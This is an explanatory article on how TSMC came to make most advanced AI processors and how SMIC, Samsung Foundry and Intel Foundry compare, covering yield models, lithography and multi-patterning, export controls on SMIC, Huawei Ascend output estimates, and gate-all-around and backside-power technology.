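# TSMC and its rivals SMIC, Samsung Foundry and Intel Foundry in AI chipmaking

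## How TSMC came to make most advanced AI chips, to 2022

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It makes most of the advanced processors that train and run AI systems, including those of Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) became the standard hardware for AI. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) in China, Samsung Foundry in South Korea and Intel Foundry in the United States offer an alternative or are trying to. Intel led in manufacturing until about 2018, and TSMC owes much of its position to problems at other chipmakers.

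### What a foundry sells

In 1985 Taiwan's government recruited Morris Chang, who had worked at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, to help it build a chip industry. TSMC was founded in 1987 as a joint venture. According to *A Brief History of TSMC* (Nenni, 2012), the government held 21%, the Dutch electronics company Philips 28%, and private investors the rest.

The new company would only manufacture chips. TSMC sells none under its own name, so it does not compete directly with its customers, as it told investors in its 2014 annual report. This is a commercial advantage because a chip designer has to show the foundry its finished design and say well in advance how many chips it expects to need. A designer that uses Samsung or Intel gives that information to a company that sells chips of its own. The model also spreads the cost of a factory over many buyers. TSMC had 453 customers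 in 2014 and, according to its *Company Profile*, 534 in 2025.

### From a design to a finished AI processor

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia lay out a circuit of tens of billions of transistors, following the foundry's rules for a particular manufacturing process. They then send the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry turns the design into masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer of the chip. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit material on it. The foundry repeats this for each layer until the wafer holds a grid of identical chips, then tests them and cuts them apart into pieces called dies.

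Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node and has a name that looks like a measurement, such as 10nm, 7nm or 4nm. The number once gave the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off, but it stopped doing so long ago. A 7nm transistor has a gate 15nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*. The names are now just labels, and one company's 10nm process can pack transistors about as densely as another's 7nm process.

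Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, uses wavelengths down to 193nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5nm, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. A factory without EUV can still print a very fine layer by splitting it into several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning, but the extra steps slow production and spoil more chips.

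An AI processor needs fast memory as well as a working die, because it has to fetch enormous amounts of data and ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board is too slow to supply it. Designers therefore surround the die with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging joins the two. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring that connects them. The whole assembly then goes onto a base that connects it to the board. TSMC has produced CoWoS in volume since 2012. Its third generation, in 2016, was the first to join a processor with HBM, and Nvidia adopted it for the P100 GPU, according to TrendForce. By the time demand for AI chips took off, TSMC had years of experience in both making processor dies and packaging them with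 memory.

### Why large chips punish a weak process

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The simplest model of it assumes that defects land on the wafer at random, evenly and independently of one another. A die of area A then collects A × D defects on average, where D is the number of defects per unit area, and the chance that it collects none at all is

Y = exp(−A × D)

This example compares a 1 cm² phone chip with an 8 cm² AI chip, each made on a process with few defects and on one with more. The defect densities are illustrative and do not describe any particular foundry.

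| Defects per cm² | Phone chip, 1 cm² | AI chip, 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 90% | about 45% |
| 0.5 | about 61% | about 2% |

If both move to the process with more defects, the phone-chip maker loses about a third of its good dies, which it may be able to survive at a discount, but the AI-chip maker loses nearly all of them. A standard 300mm wafer fits roughly sixty dies of 8 cm², of which about 27 are good with the cleaner process and only one with the other.

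Real factories get higher yields than this simple model predicts, because defects tend to cluster on a few dies and leave others clean. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* calls the model overly pessimistic for this reason, and a technical note, *Yield Models*, also finds that it underestimates yield on large dies. The usual correction adds a cluster parameter α and gives Y = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α). With α = 2, the AI chip's yield rises from 2% to 11% on the bad process and from 45% to 51% on the good one. Clustering therefore helps the bad process more, but the gap between the two remains large.

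Designers can also make faulty dies usable. An Nvidia GPU consists largely of copies of one computing block, the streaming multiprocessor, and Nvidia can switch off the copies that fail and sell the chip with the rest working. The die of its A100, the AI chip it announced in 2020, has 128 of these blocks, of which the product uses 108. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* attributed the gap to yields on such a large chip. The share of AI dies that a foundry can sell is therefore well above the share that have no defects. But a defect in circuitry that all the blocks depend on can still ruin the die, and a process with enough defects will leave too few working blocks.

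### How the rivals fell behind

Intel made chips mainly for itself, and for years it moved to a new node about every two years: 45nm in 2007, 32nm in 2009, 22nm in 2011 and 14nm in 2014. It planned to ship 10nm processors in the second half of 2016. In July 2015 it postponed mass production to 2017, then later to 2018, and in April 2018 to 2019. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) attributes the delays to multi-patterning. Intel was aiming for a very high transistor density using only DUV, so some features needed four, five or even six exposures. Each additional step introduces more defects, which increases D in the formula. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told analysts that yields were improving, but more slowly than the company had expected. Intel still shipped a small number of 10nm chips in 2018.

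TSMC began offering 7nm that same year. Since engineers regarded Intel's 10nm as roughly the equal of other companies' 7nm, this put TSMC ahead.

A second competitor, GlobalFoundries, stopped work on 7nm chips on 27 August 2018. The foundry, whose most advanced factory was in Malta, New York, had bought at least one EUV machine and had expected limited production of 7nm chips by the end of the year. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reports that too few customers needed 7nm chips for the process to make a profit. That is the company's own account, and cause and effect are somewhat unclear because AMD, once its biggest processor customer, was already working with TSMC on 7nm. AMD now said it would concentrate its 7nm products at TSMC, starting with a GPU later in 2018 and a server processor in 2019.

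Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC remained at the leading edge of chipmaking. Intel's factories mostly made Intel's own chips, so designers without factories had in practice to choose between Samsung and TSMC. Of the three companies, only TSMC competed with none of its potential customers.

Samsung won large orders in this period, then lost them. Nvidia split its 2020 generation of chips between the two foundries. TSMC made the A100 on its 7nm process, while Samsung made the GeForce RTX 30 series of gaming chips, which Nvidia presented on 1 September 2020, on its 8nm process, as James reported in *Nvidia confirms Samsung 8nm process for RTX 3090*. Two years later, Nvidia moved to TSMC for the RTX 40 series. It said the new chips had twice the power efficiency of the old, but credited the design as well as the process, according to Electronic Design's *NVIDIA's Lovelace GPU Upgrades Graphics with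 AI* (2022), so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from changing foundry.

Qualcomm, the American designer of phone processors, provides a cleaner test. Samsung made Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 on its 4nm line. On 20 May 2022 Qualcomm announced the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, essentially the same chip made on TSMC's 4nm line. *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1* (Smith, 2022) reports that the processor and graphics cores were 30% more power-efficient at the same clock speed, and that the whole chip used 15% less power in ordinary use, even at higher clock speeds. These are Qualcomm's own figures, but so little else changed that most of the difference must come from the change of factory.

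Yield seems to have been Samsung's other problem. PhoneArena's *TSMC takes another Snapdragon chip away from Samsung Foundry* put Samsung's 4nm yield at the time at 35%, against 70% for TSMC. If both figures are right, and random defects account for the failures, the simple formula implies about three times as many defects per square centimetre at Samsung for chips of equal size. A phone-chip maker could tolerate that defect rate for a while, but it would have been ruinous for a die of 8 cm². Qualcomm stayed with TSMC for its next flagship, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2.

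### How SMIC lost access to EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, was well behind all of these companies, and governments then blocked the usual way of catching up. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, priced at about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. ASML never named the buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes what followed. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules could restrict the sale of a foreign product if American components made up more than 25% of its value, but an audit found that the EUV machine fell short of that. So Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019, and in July Rutte received an American intelligence report at the White House. ASML's licence had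 expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

Reuters reported that the Dutch made the decision, and that Washington pressured them into it because it had no rule that applied. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took the same view in The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point* (2021), saying the Dutch would have approved the licence if left alone. Some later accounts instead attribute the decision to American law. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), for example, refers to US rules from 2019 that stopped ASML's EUV sales to China.

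On 18 December 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List, a register of organisations to which exporters may not send American equipment and other technology without a licence, citing its ties to China's military industry. Applications to export items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below would face a presumption of denial, meaning officials would reject them unless the exporter made a strong case. SMIC was mostly producing at much older nodes, and a Commerce official called the restriction "a forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). SMIC said the listing would hurt its development of processes at 10nm and below, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC's Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses*.

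The restrictions had gaps. The threshold was based on a node name, which doesn't correspond to any measurement on the chip, and a tool useful at both 14nm and 7nm is hard to describe as uniquely required for either. ASML also kept selling DUV machines to China. Intel's 10nm process used only DUV, and GlobalFoundries had planned to start 7nm production without EUV and add it later to cut costs. SMIC therefore still had a way to make 7nm-class chips, though it was slow and expensive.

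### The position in 2022

TSMC made both of Nvidia's main AI chips of the period. The figures below are from Nvidia (2020) and Nvidia (2022); the H100 speed figures were preliminary.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | March 2022 |
| TSMC process | N7 (7nm) | 4N |
| Die area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 80 billion |
| Computing blocks in use | 108 of 128 | 132 of 144 (114 in the PCIe card version) |
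| Memory | 40 GB of HBM2 | 80 GB of HBM3 (HBM2e in the card version) |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic, operations per second | 312 trillion | about 1,000 trillion |

Both dies are close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm². Nvidia could hardly make the H100's die bigger, so it needed a denser process to fit the extra 26 billion transistors. The foundry also had to keep defects low enough to make 8 cm² dies profitably. Samsung's record at 4nm gave Nvidia little reason to choose it, Intel was still recovering from its problems with 10nm, and SMIC had no EUV machines.

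A supplier this hard to replace is a chokepoint, which in one sense means a point where supply can fail. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so an earthquake or a blockade there could cut off most of the world's advanced AI chips. Supply can also fall short without a disaster. In July 2023, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) found in *AI Expansion* that the main limit on the supply of AI processors was TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging, and they expected the resulting GPU shortage to last until the middle of 2024.

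The other is a point where governments can control supply. When only one company can supply a product, a government that can command or persuade that company decides who gets it, as SMIC discovered with ASML. TSMC's customers face the same risk.

A rival to TSMC can reduce the risk of a supply disruption without weakening US export controls, or the reverse. If Samsung or Intel made good AI chips in quantity, buyers would be safer against trouble in Taiwan, but Washington could expect to bring both companies under the same export rules, because Intel is American and Samsung is based in an allied country. SMIC's chips would do little for an American buyer worried about an earthquake, but they would give Chinese buyers a source that Washington cannot simply order to stop.

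## SMIC's 7nm-class chips and Huawei's Ascend processors, 2022 to 2026

SMIC has made 7nm-class chips since 2022 using only DUV machines. Its most important customer for them is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, which designs its own phone processors (Kirin) and AI processors (Ascend). Huawei bought its best chips from TSMC until US export controls ended that business in late 2020. It had been the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and one of the first for its 5nm process (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

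### How SMIC prints fine wires without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on its numerical aperture, NA, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating, and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. The smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36nm, and the smallest pitch is about 71nm. The finest wires on a 7nm-class chip have a pitch of about 40nm, which is too small for a single exposure.

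Factories make lines at pitches below 71nm with self-aligned double patterning. They print lines at a wide pitch, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. Then they remove the original lines. Each line leaves behind two strips of film, so there are twice as many strips as there were lines, at half the pitch. This brings the limit down to about 36nm. Factories repeat the procedure for finer pitches, using the strips from the first round as the lines for the second. This four-fold patterning has a limit of about 18nm.

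The extra steps slow production. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. A long cycle also slows improvements in yield, because engineers wait months to find out whether a change has worked.

Alignment is also harder. The film only produces long parallel lines, so the factory needs further masks to cut them to length, and each mask has to line up within a few nanometres of the pattern already on the wafer. A cut in the wrong place can break a wire or leave two wires joined. Uneven film also makes the wires uneven. In the finest layer of SMIC's newest process, Ahmad and Wagner measured widths alternating between 21.5nm and 24nm. The added steps also lower yield, as they did at Intel.

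SMIC makes its 7nm-class chips largely with imported machines. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's NXT:1980 lithography machine can do 7nm-class work, and that in September 2025 ASML could still sell it to China, including to some SMIC sites.

### What the teardowns found

SMIC says little about these processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from teardowns, in which engineers take the processor out of a product and measure its features under an electron microscope.

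The first process, N+1, became publicly known in 2022 through a Bitcoin mining chip. Such chips are an easy first product because they are small and consist mostly of copies of one simple circuit, so a foundry can make them despite a poor yield.

The second, N+2, appeared in a product that was much harder to make. In September 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, found it in the Kirin 9000S, the main processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The die measures 107 mm², 2% more than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei at 5nm. Its features are finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than those of 5nm chips, and the spacing of its gates and lowest wires matches 7nm. Huawei's N+2 phone chips have two AI cores, one fewer than the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, probably to save area, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

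Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that month that she had no evidence China could make 7nm chips at scale. TechInsights' vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, expected the discovery to bring tighter restrictions. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools in October, although officials had started work on the changes before the phone appeared.

SMIC uses the third process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030 for Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 was still clearly less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. In June 2026 Ahmad and Wagner published their own teardown, comparing the chip with a MediaTek phone processor made on TSMC's N6, a 7nm-class process that uses some EUV. The N+2 column below is calculated from the percentage changes they give.

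| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Finest metal pitch | about 40nm | 32.5nm | about 40nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The 32.5nm metal pitch attracted attention because it is tighter than the 36nm in Panther Lake, a processor that Intel makes on 18A, its 2nm-class process. But the figure describes only one layer, the short wires inside a cell, which is the small block of transistors that designers repeat to build logic. Density depends on the area of the whole cell. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5% lead in density comes entirely from its cells being 5% shorter. Intel had less reason to tighten the metal pitch because 18A moves the power wiring to the back of the chip and Panther Lake uses many larger, faster cells. The densest cells on 18A still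 hold about 60% more transistors per square millimetre than N+3's.

SMIC's density also costs more to achieve, because the 32.5nm layer needs quadruple patterning, while the lower wires on TSMC's N6 need only double patterning.

The efficiency results are much worse than the density results. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5W, while Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1W, or more than five times as much per watt. This is a demanding comparison for N+3, because Apple uses newer TSMC processes and better core designs. Apple's 5nm M1, from 2020, is a closer match, but its fast core is still 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to both the process and Huawei's designs, but their teardown cannot show how much each contributes.

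By one estimate, a further SMIC process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per mm², roughly the same as TSMC's 5nm process. Reaching that density would require four-fold patterning on at least one more wiring layer.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

The Kirin 9030 die measures about 140 mm². An AI processor needs far more silicon. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, joins two dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The older 910B has one die.

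Many of these dies came from TSMC. Export controls barred TSMC from making them for Huawei, but in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after a diverted die was discovered, and TechInsights later found TSMC dies in a teardown of the 910C, Particle News reported.

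Huawei had more TSMC dies than it needed at the time. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. At one die per 910B and two per 910C, those shipments required 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. SMIC made some of them, but the TSMC dies could have covered the whole amount, even if a fifth were lost in packaging. Ascend shipments up to 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what SMIC can do.

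The Ascend 950, in mass production since early 2026, depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei gave it two smaller dies of about 400 mm² each, probably to improve yield. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, the simple yield formula gives 18% for a 665 mm² die and 35% for a 400 mm² die. At those yields, the smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, because less silicon is lost when a die fails.

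SMIC's real yields are unknown. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a pseudonymous July 2026 column on a Chinese technology site, puts the N+2 yield just above 50% in 2025 but does not give the die size, so the figure means little. The same formula predicts a yield of about 1% for a 910C die if the figure refers to a 107 mm² phone chip, and nearly 90% for phone chips if it refers to the 910C die. Patel and colleagues say only that yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes are poor, and that SMIC therefore gave most of its advanced capacity to phone chips.

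### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Estimates of output differ partly because they measure different things. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* (September 2025) summarises a production plan described by Bloomberg's sources. *华为“韬定律”新进展* (September 2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports the market research firm IDC's count of shipments within China. The other two estimates are models of how many chips Huawei could make with its supplies.

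| Source | Date | Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Model of die and HBM supply | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| Bloomberg's sources, in KrASIA | September 2025 | People familiar with the plan | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only); up to 1.6 million dies in all |
| IDC, in 华尔街见闻 | September 2026 | Shipments in China | 812,000 | no figure |
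| Epoch AI | 2026 | Model of each source of memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

For 2025, three of the four estimates are about 800,000. The estimates for 2026 differ much more. Epoch AI's 1.5 million processors would contain about 3 million dies, nearly twice the highest number Bloomberg's sources expected a year earlier, though the newer dies are smaller. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Epoch AI's figure is therefore the best available estimate, but 2026 has not ended.

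### Memory or wafers

Memory supply explains the gap between 300,000 and 1.5 million. Patel and colleagues argued that the bottleneck had moved from SMIC to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. China had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, but its own memory maker, CXMT, had hardly started producing it. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

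Epoch AI gives a total five times as high, but it also estimates that Chinese HBM supports only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's capacity from the same research firm, SemiAnalysis. Of the remaining Ascends in Epoch AI's total, 430,000 use HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled in during 2026. Another 750,000 are a version called the 950PR, which probably uses no HBM.

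Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. The chip is meant for the stage at which a model reads its prompt. Slower memory reduces performance less at that stage, because it takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little traffic to and from memory.

A rough calculation suggests that SMIC could make many more Ascend dies than Huawei has HBM for. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would require 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², about 50 of which work at a 35% yield. SMIC would then need about 3,600 wafers a month for a year, or 6% of its estimated advanced capacity. At half that yield, it would need about 12%.

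Industry commentators nevertheless describe a shortage of wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that it has to compete for SMIC's wafers with Huawei's Ascend and phone chips. The 钛媒体 column gives the most detailed account of how SMIC divides its N+2 capacity: 43% to Huawei, 9% to 11% to Cambricon, and the rest to everyone else, with supply for 2.6 million AI chips against demand for 4.2 million. These figures are inconsistent, so the column is better evidence of a shortage than of its size. It gives Huawei 15,000 wafers out of 70,000 a month, which is 21%, and 2.6 million chips a year from 70,000 wafers a month would mean about three chips per wafer.

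Both accounts can be right. HBM is the tighter limit for Huawei, which gets priority for SMIC's wafers, while a smaller designer may get neither HBM nor wafers. If more chips omit HBM, as the 950PR does, wafers will matter more. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Huawei's roadmap and Chinese lithography

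At the same event, Huawei moved up the launch of its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei promises to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970. Little of this gain can come from SMIC's process improvements. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3 and the 970 to move to N+4, which is about 20% denser, so Huawei will need bigger dies or more of them in each package. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, but Epoch AI does not expect this in an Ascend chip before 2030.

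A Chinese EUV machine would remove the need for most of the multi-patterning, but in August 2026 China's prototype had not yet made a chip, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. It produces 15W, while ASML's production machines use several hundred, and a weak source means slow exposures. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production. Chinese production of the older DUV technology is also at an early stage. Firms have begun to make the water-immersion machines that SMIC needs, but James gives their target as five a year, against 130 from ASML.

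### Whether export controls held SMIC back or helped it

Epoch AI concludes that export controls have made it much harder and slower for Huawei to compete. The Ascend 950 performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, under 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, over three times Epoch AI's estimate of its actual output. That calculation leaves the other controls in place. With access to TSMC as well, Huawei would have had better chips.

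James (2026) argues in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the controls instead gave SMIC a captive market. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue was 36.1% higher than a year earlier, its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, and it was raising prices. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8% of it from China, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

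Most of SMIC's revenue comes from older nodes, so these totals do not measure AI chip output. Consumer electronics accounted for 44% of revenue in the second quarter and smartphones for 17%, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). SMIC credited "AI-related" chips for its strong third quarter, but the ones it named were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, not AI processors.

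IDC counted about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Chinese companies 1.65 million, so the market was hardly captive. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share in China had dropped to zero, which leaves Chinese designers with more demand than they can meet. If Huawei reaches 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Cambricon reaches 500,000, their combined shipments will have risen by about 1.1 million in a year, half of what Nvidia shipped in China in 2025.

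The export controls seem to have reduced China's supply of AI computing while sending SMIC orders that TSMC would otherwise have won. Some of those orders might have come anyway, since Beijing wants domestic chips whatever Washington does. SMIC may also have to share the orders with another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's instructions. That would make sanctions aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

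## Samsung and Intel struggle to win customers, 2022 to July 2025

Samsung and Intel can buy the EUV machines that SMIC cannot. Each tried to catch up with TSMC by adopting a new technology before TSMC did. Samsung moved to a new kind of transistor in 2022, and Intel combined the same kind of transistor with a new way of delivering power. Both put their technology into production, but by mid-July 2025 neither had won a major outside customer for it.

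### Gate-all-around transistors

A transistor's gate controls the current through a piece of silicon called the channel. As engineers make the gate shorter, its control weakens, and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. The leading foundries had reduced this leakage with FinFETs, in which the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate covers all four sides of each sheet.

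Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *New structure transistors for advanced technology node CMOS ICs*, describe the advantage with a length λ:

λ = √(ε_Si × t_Si × t_ox / (n × ε_ox))

Here n is the number of sides that the gate covers, t_Si is the thickness of the channel, and t_ox is the thickness of the insulator between channel and gate. The two ε terms are electrical constants of those materials. The gate has to be at least four times as long as λ. Covering four sides instead of three reduces both λ and the minimum gate length by 13% if nothing else changes. A stack of sheets can also carry more current than fins in the same area, and designers can make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power.

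About 80% of the manufacturing steps are the same as for a FinFET, but some of the new ones are very difficult. The factory deposits alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and cuts them into pillars. Later it etches away the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets suspended, and fills the gaps with insulator and metal. Semiconductor Engineering reports that this etch can typically remove no more than 0.5nm of the silicon. Adding germanium makes the etch more selective but also strains the crystal and can cause defects. Varying the width of the sheets makes the etch harder, because narrow sheets come free first and may erode while the factory is still freeing the wide ones.

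### PowerVia and the design of 18A

Intel's 18A process combines gate-all-around transistors with PowerVia, which delivers power through the back of the wafer. On an ordinary chip, power and signal wires share limited space in the layers above the transistors, and voltage drops as power passes down through 15 or more layers.

Smith (2023), in *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech*, explains how Intel separates the power wiring from the signal wiring. Intel builds the transistors and signal wires as usual, then bonds a blank carrier wafer on top for support. It turns the wafer over, polishes away almost all the remaining silicon until it reaches the bottom of the transistors, and builds the power wiring there.

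Intel had changed too much at once at 10nm, so it first tried PowerVia with FinFETs, on a version of its older Intel 4 process. That way, a problem with PowerVia would not delay its new transistors, or vice versa. AnandTech's *Blue Sky Creek* reports that the test chip, which had four-core dies of 33 mm², ran up to 6% faster and had a 30% smaller voltage drop. Moving the power wires to the back also let Intel relax the finest metal pitch from 30nm to 36nm and still make each cell 12.5% smaller. According to Intel (2026), relaxed spacing helps 18A use up to 44% fewer masks at two of the lowest signal layers, which helps offset the cost of the additional layers on the back.

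PowerVia also puts the transistors in the middle of the chip, where debugging tools cannot reach them directly. Heat must pass through the signal wiring and the carrier wafer to reach the cooler. Intel reported that the test chip ran no hotter than an ordinary Intel 4 chip at the same power. Intel still improved the bonding layer for 18A-P, the next version of the 18A process, and reported that temperatures rose up to 40% less than on 18A at high power density. Lower temperatures matter for AI processors because they run hot for long periods.

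Intel says its 18A process fits 30% more circuitry into the same area than its previous process, Intel 3, and uses 38% less power at the same speed. These figures do not show how 18A compares with TSMC's processes. Van Gerven (2025) cautioned in *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements* that nobody could put them in perspective until chips came out. A comparison with TSMC was available for SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* puts SRAM density at about 31.8 megabits per mm² on 18A and 38 on TSMC's 2nm process, N2.

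TSMC took fewer risks by keeping FinFETs at 3nm, planning to introduce gate-all-around transistors at 2nm in 2025, and leaving backside power for a later process due in the second half of 2026.

### Samsung's 3nm process

Samsung (2022) announced on 30 June that it had started initial production of 3nm chips with gate-all-around transistors. It claimed that, compared with its 5nm process, the new process reduced power use by up to 45%, improved performance by 23% and reduced area by 16%. It said a second generation would reduce area by 35%.

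Outsiders did not find one of these chips until 2023, when TechInsights took one out of a Bitcoin-mining machine. James, in *TSMC Goes Big, Samsung Small at 3 nm*, notes that it had no SRAM and that its wiring was almost the same as on Samsung's 4nm process. Samsung had started cautiously, much as SMIC did with its mining chip on N+1. TSMC's 3nm process first appeared in the iPhone 15's main processor, a far more demanding product.

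Samsung does not publish its yields, so the available figures come from press reports, mostly Korean. In 2024 an unnamed source told Business Korea that the yield on Samsung's gate-all-around chips was 10% to 20%, according to PhoneArena's *Samsung Foundry's pathetic 3nm yield could lead to a major processor shakeup*. PhoneArena's *Samsung just can't make enough Exynos 2500 for Galaxy S25 use*, also from 2024, cited the Korean outlet Sisa's figures of 60% for the first generation and 20% for the second. On 11 November 2024, *Here's how shockingly bad Samsung's 3nm yields currently are* (Farooqui, 2024) cited Korean reports that put the second generation's yield at a third of Samsung's initial target. On 30 May 2025, SamMobile (2025) relayed a yield of 50% for Samsung's 3nm chips, compared with more than 90% at TSMC.

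None of these figures is reliable on its own, but they all support the same conclusion. The last pair also suggests why Samsung was not a realistic choice for large AI chips. If both yields refer to phone chips of about 1 cm², the simple yield formula predicts that 43% of 8 cm² dies would be defect-free at TSMC and 0.4% at Samsung. Clustered defects and spare computing blocks would raise both numbers, but not enough to close the gap.

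Samsung's manufacturing problems affected its own phones first. It designed the Exynos 2500 processor for its second-generation 3nm process but could not make enough chips for the Galaxy S25, its main phone of early 2025, so every S25 used a Qualcomm processor made by TSMC. The Exynos 2500 eventually shipped in the Galaxy Z Flip7, a folding phone, as TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2500 (3nm) Digital Floorplan Analysis* (2025) reports.

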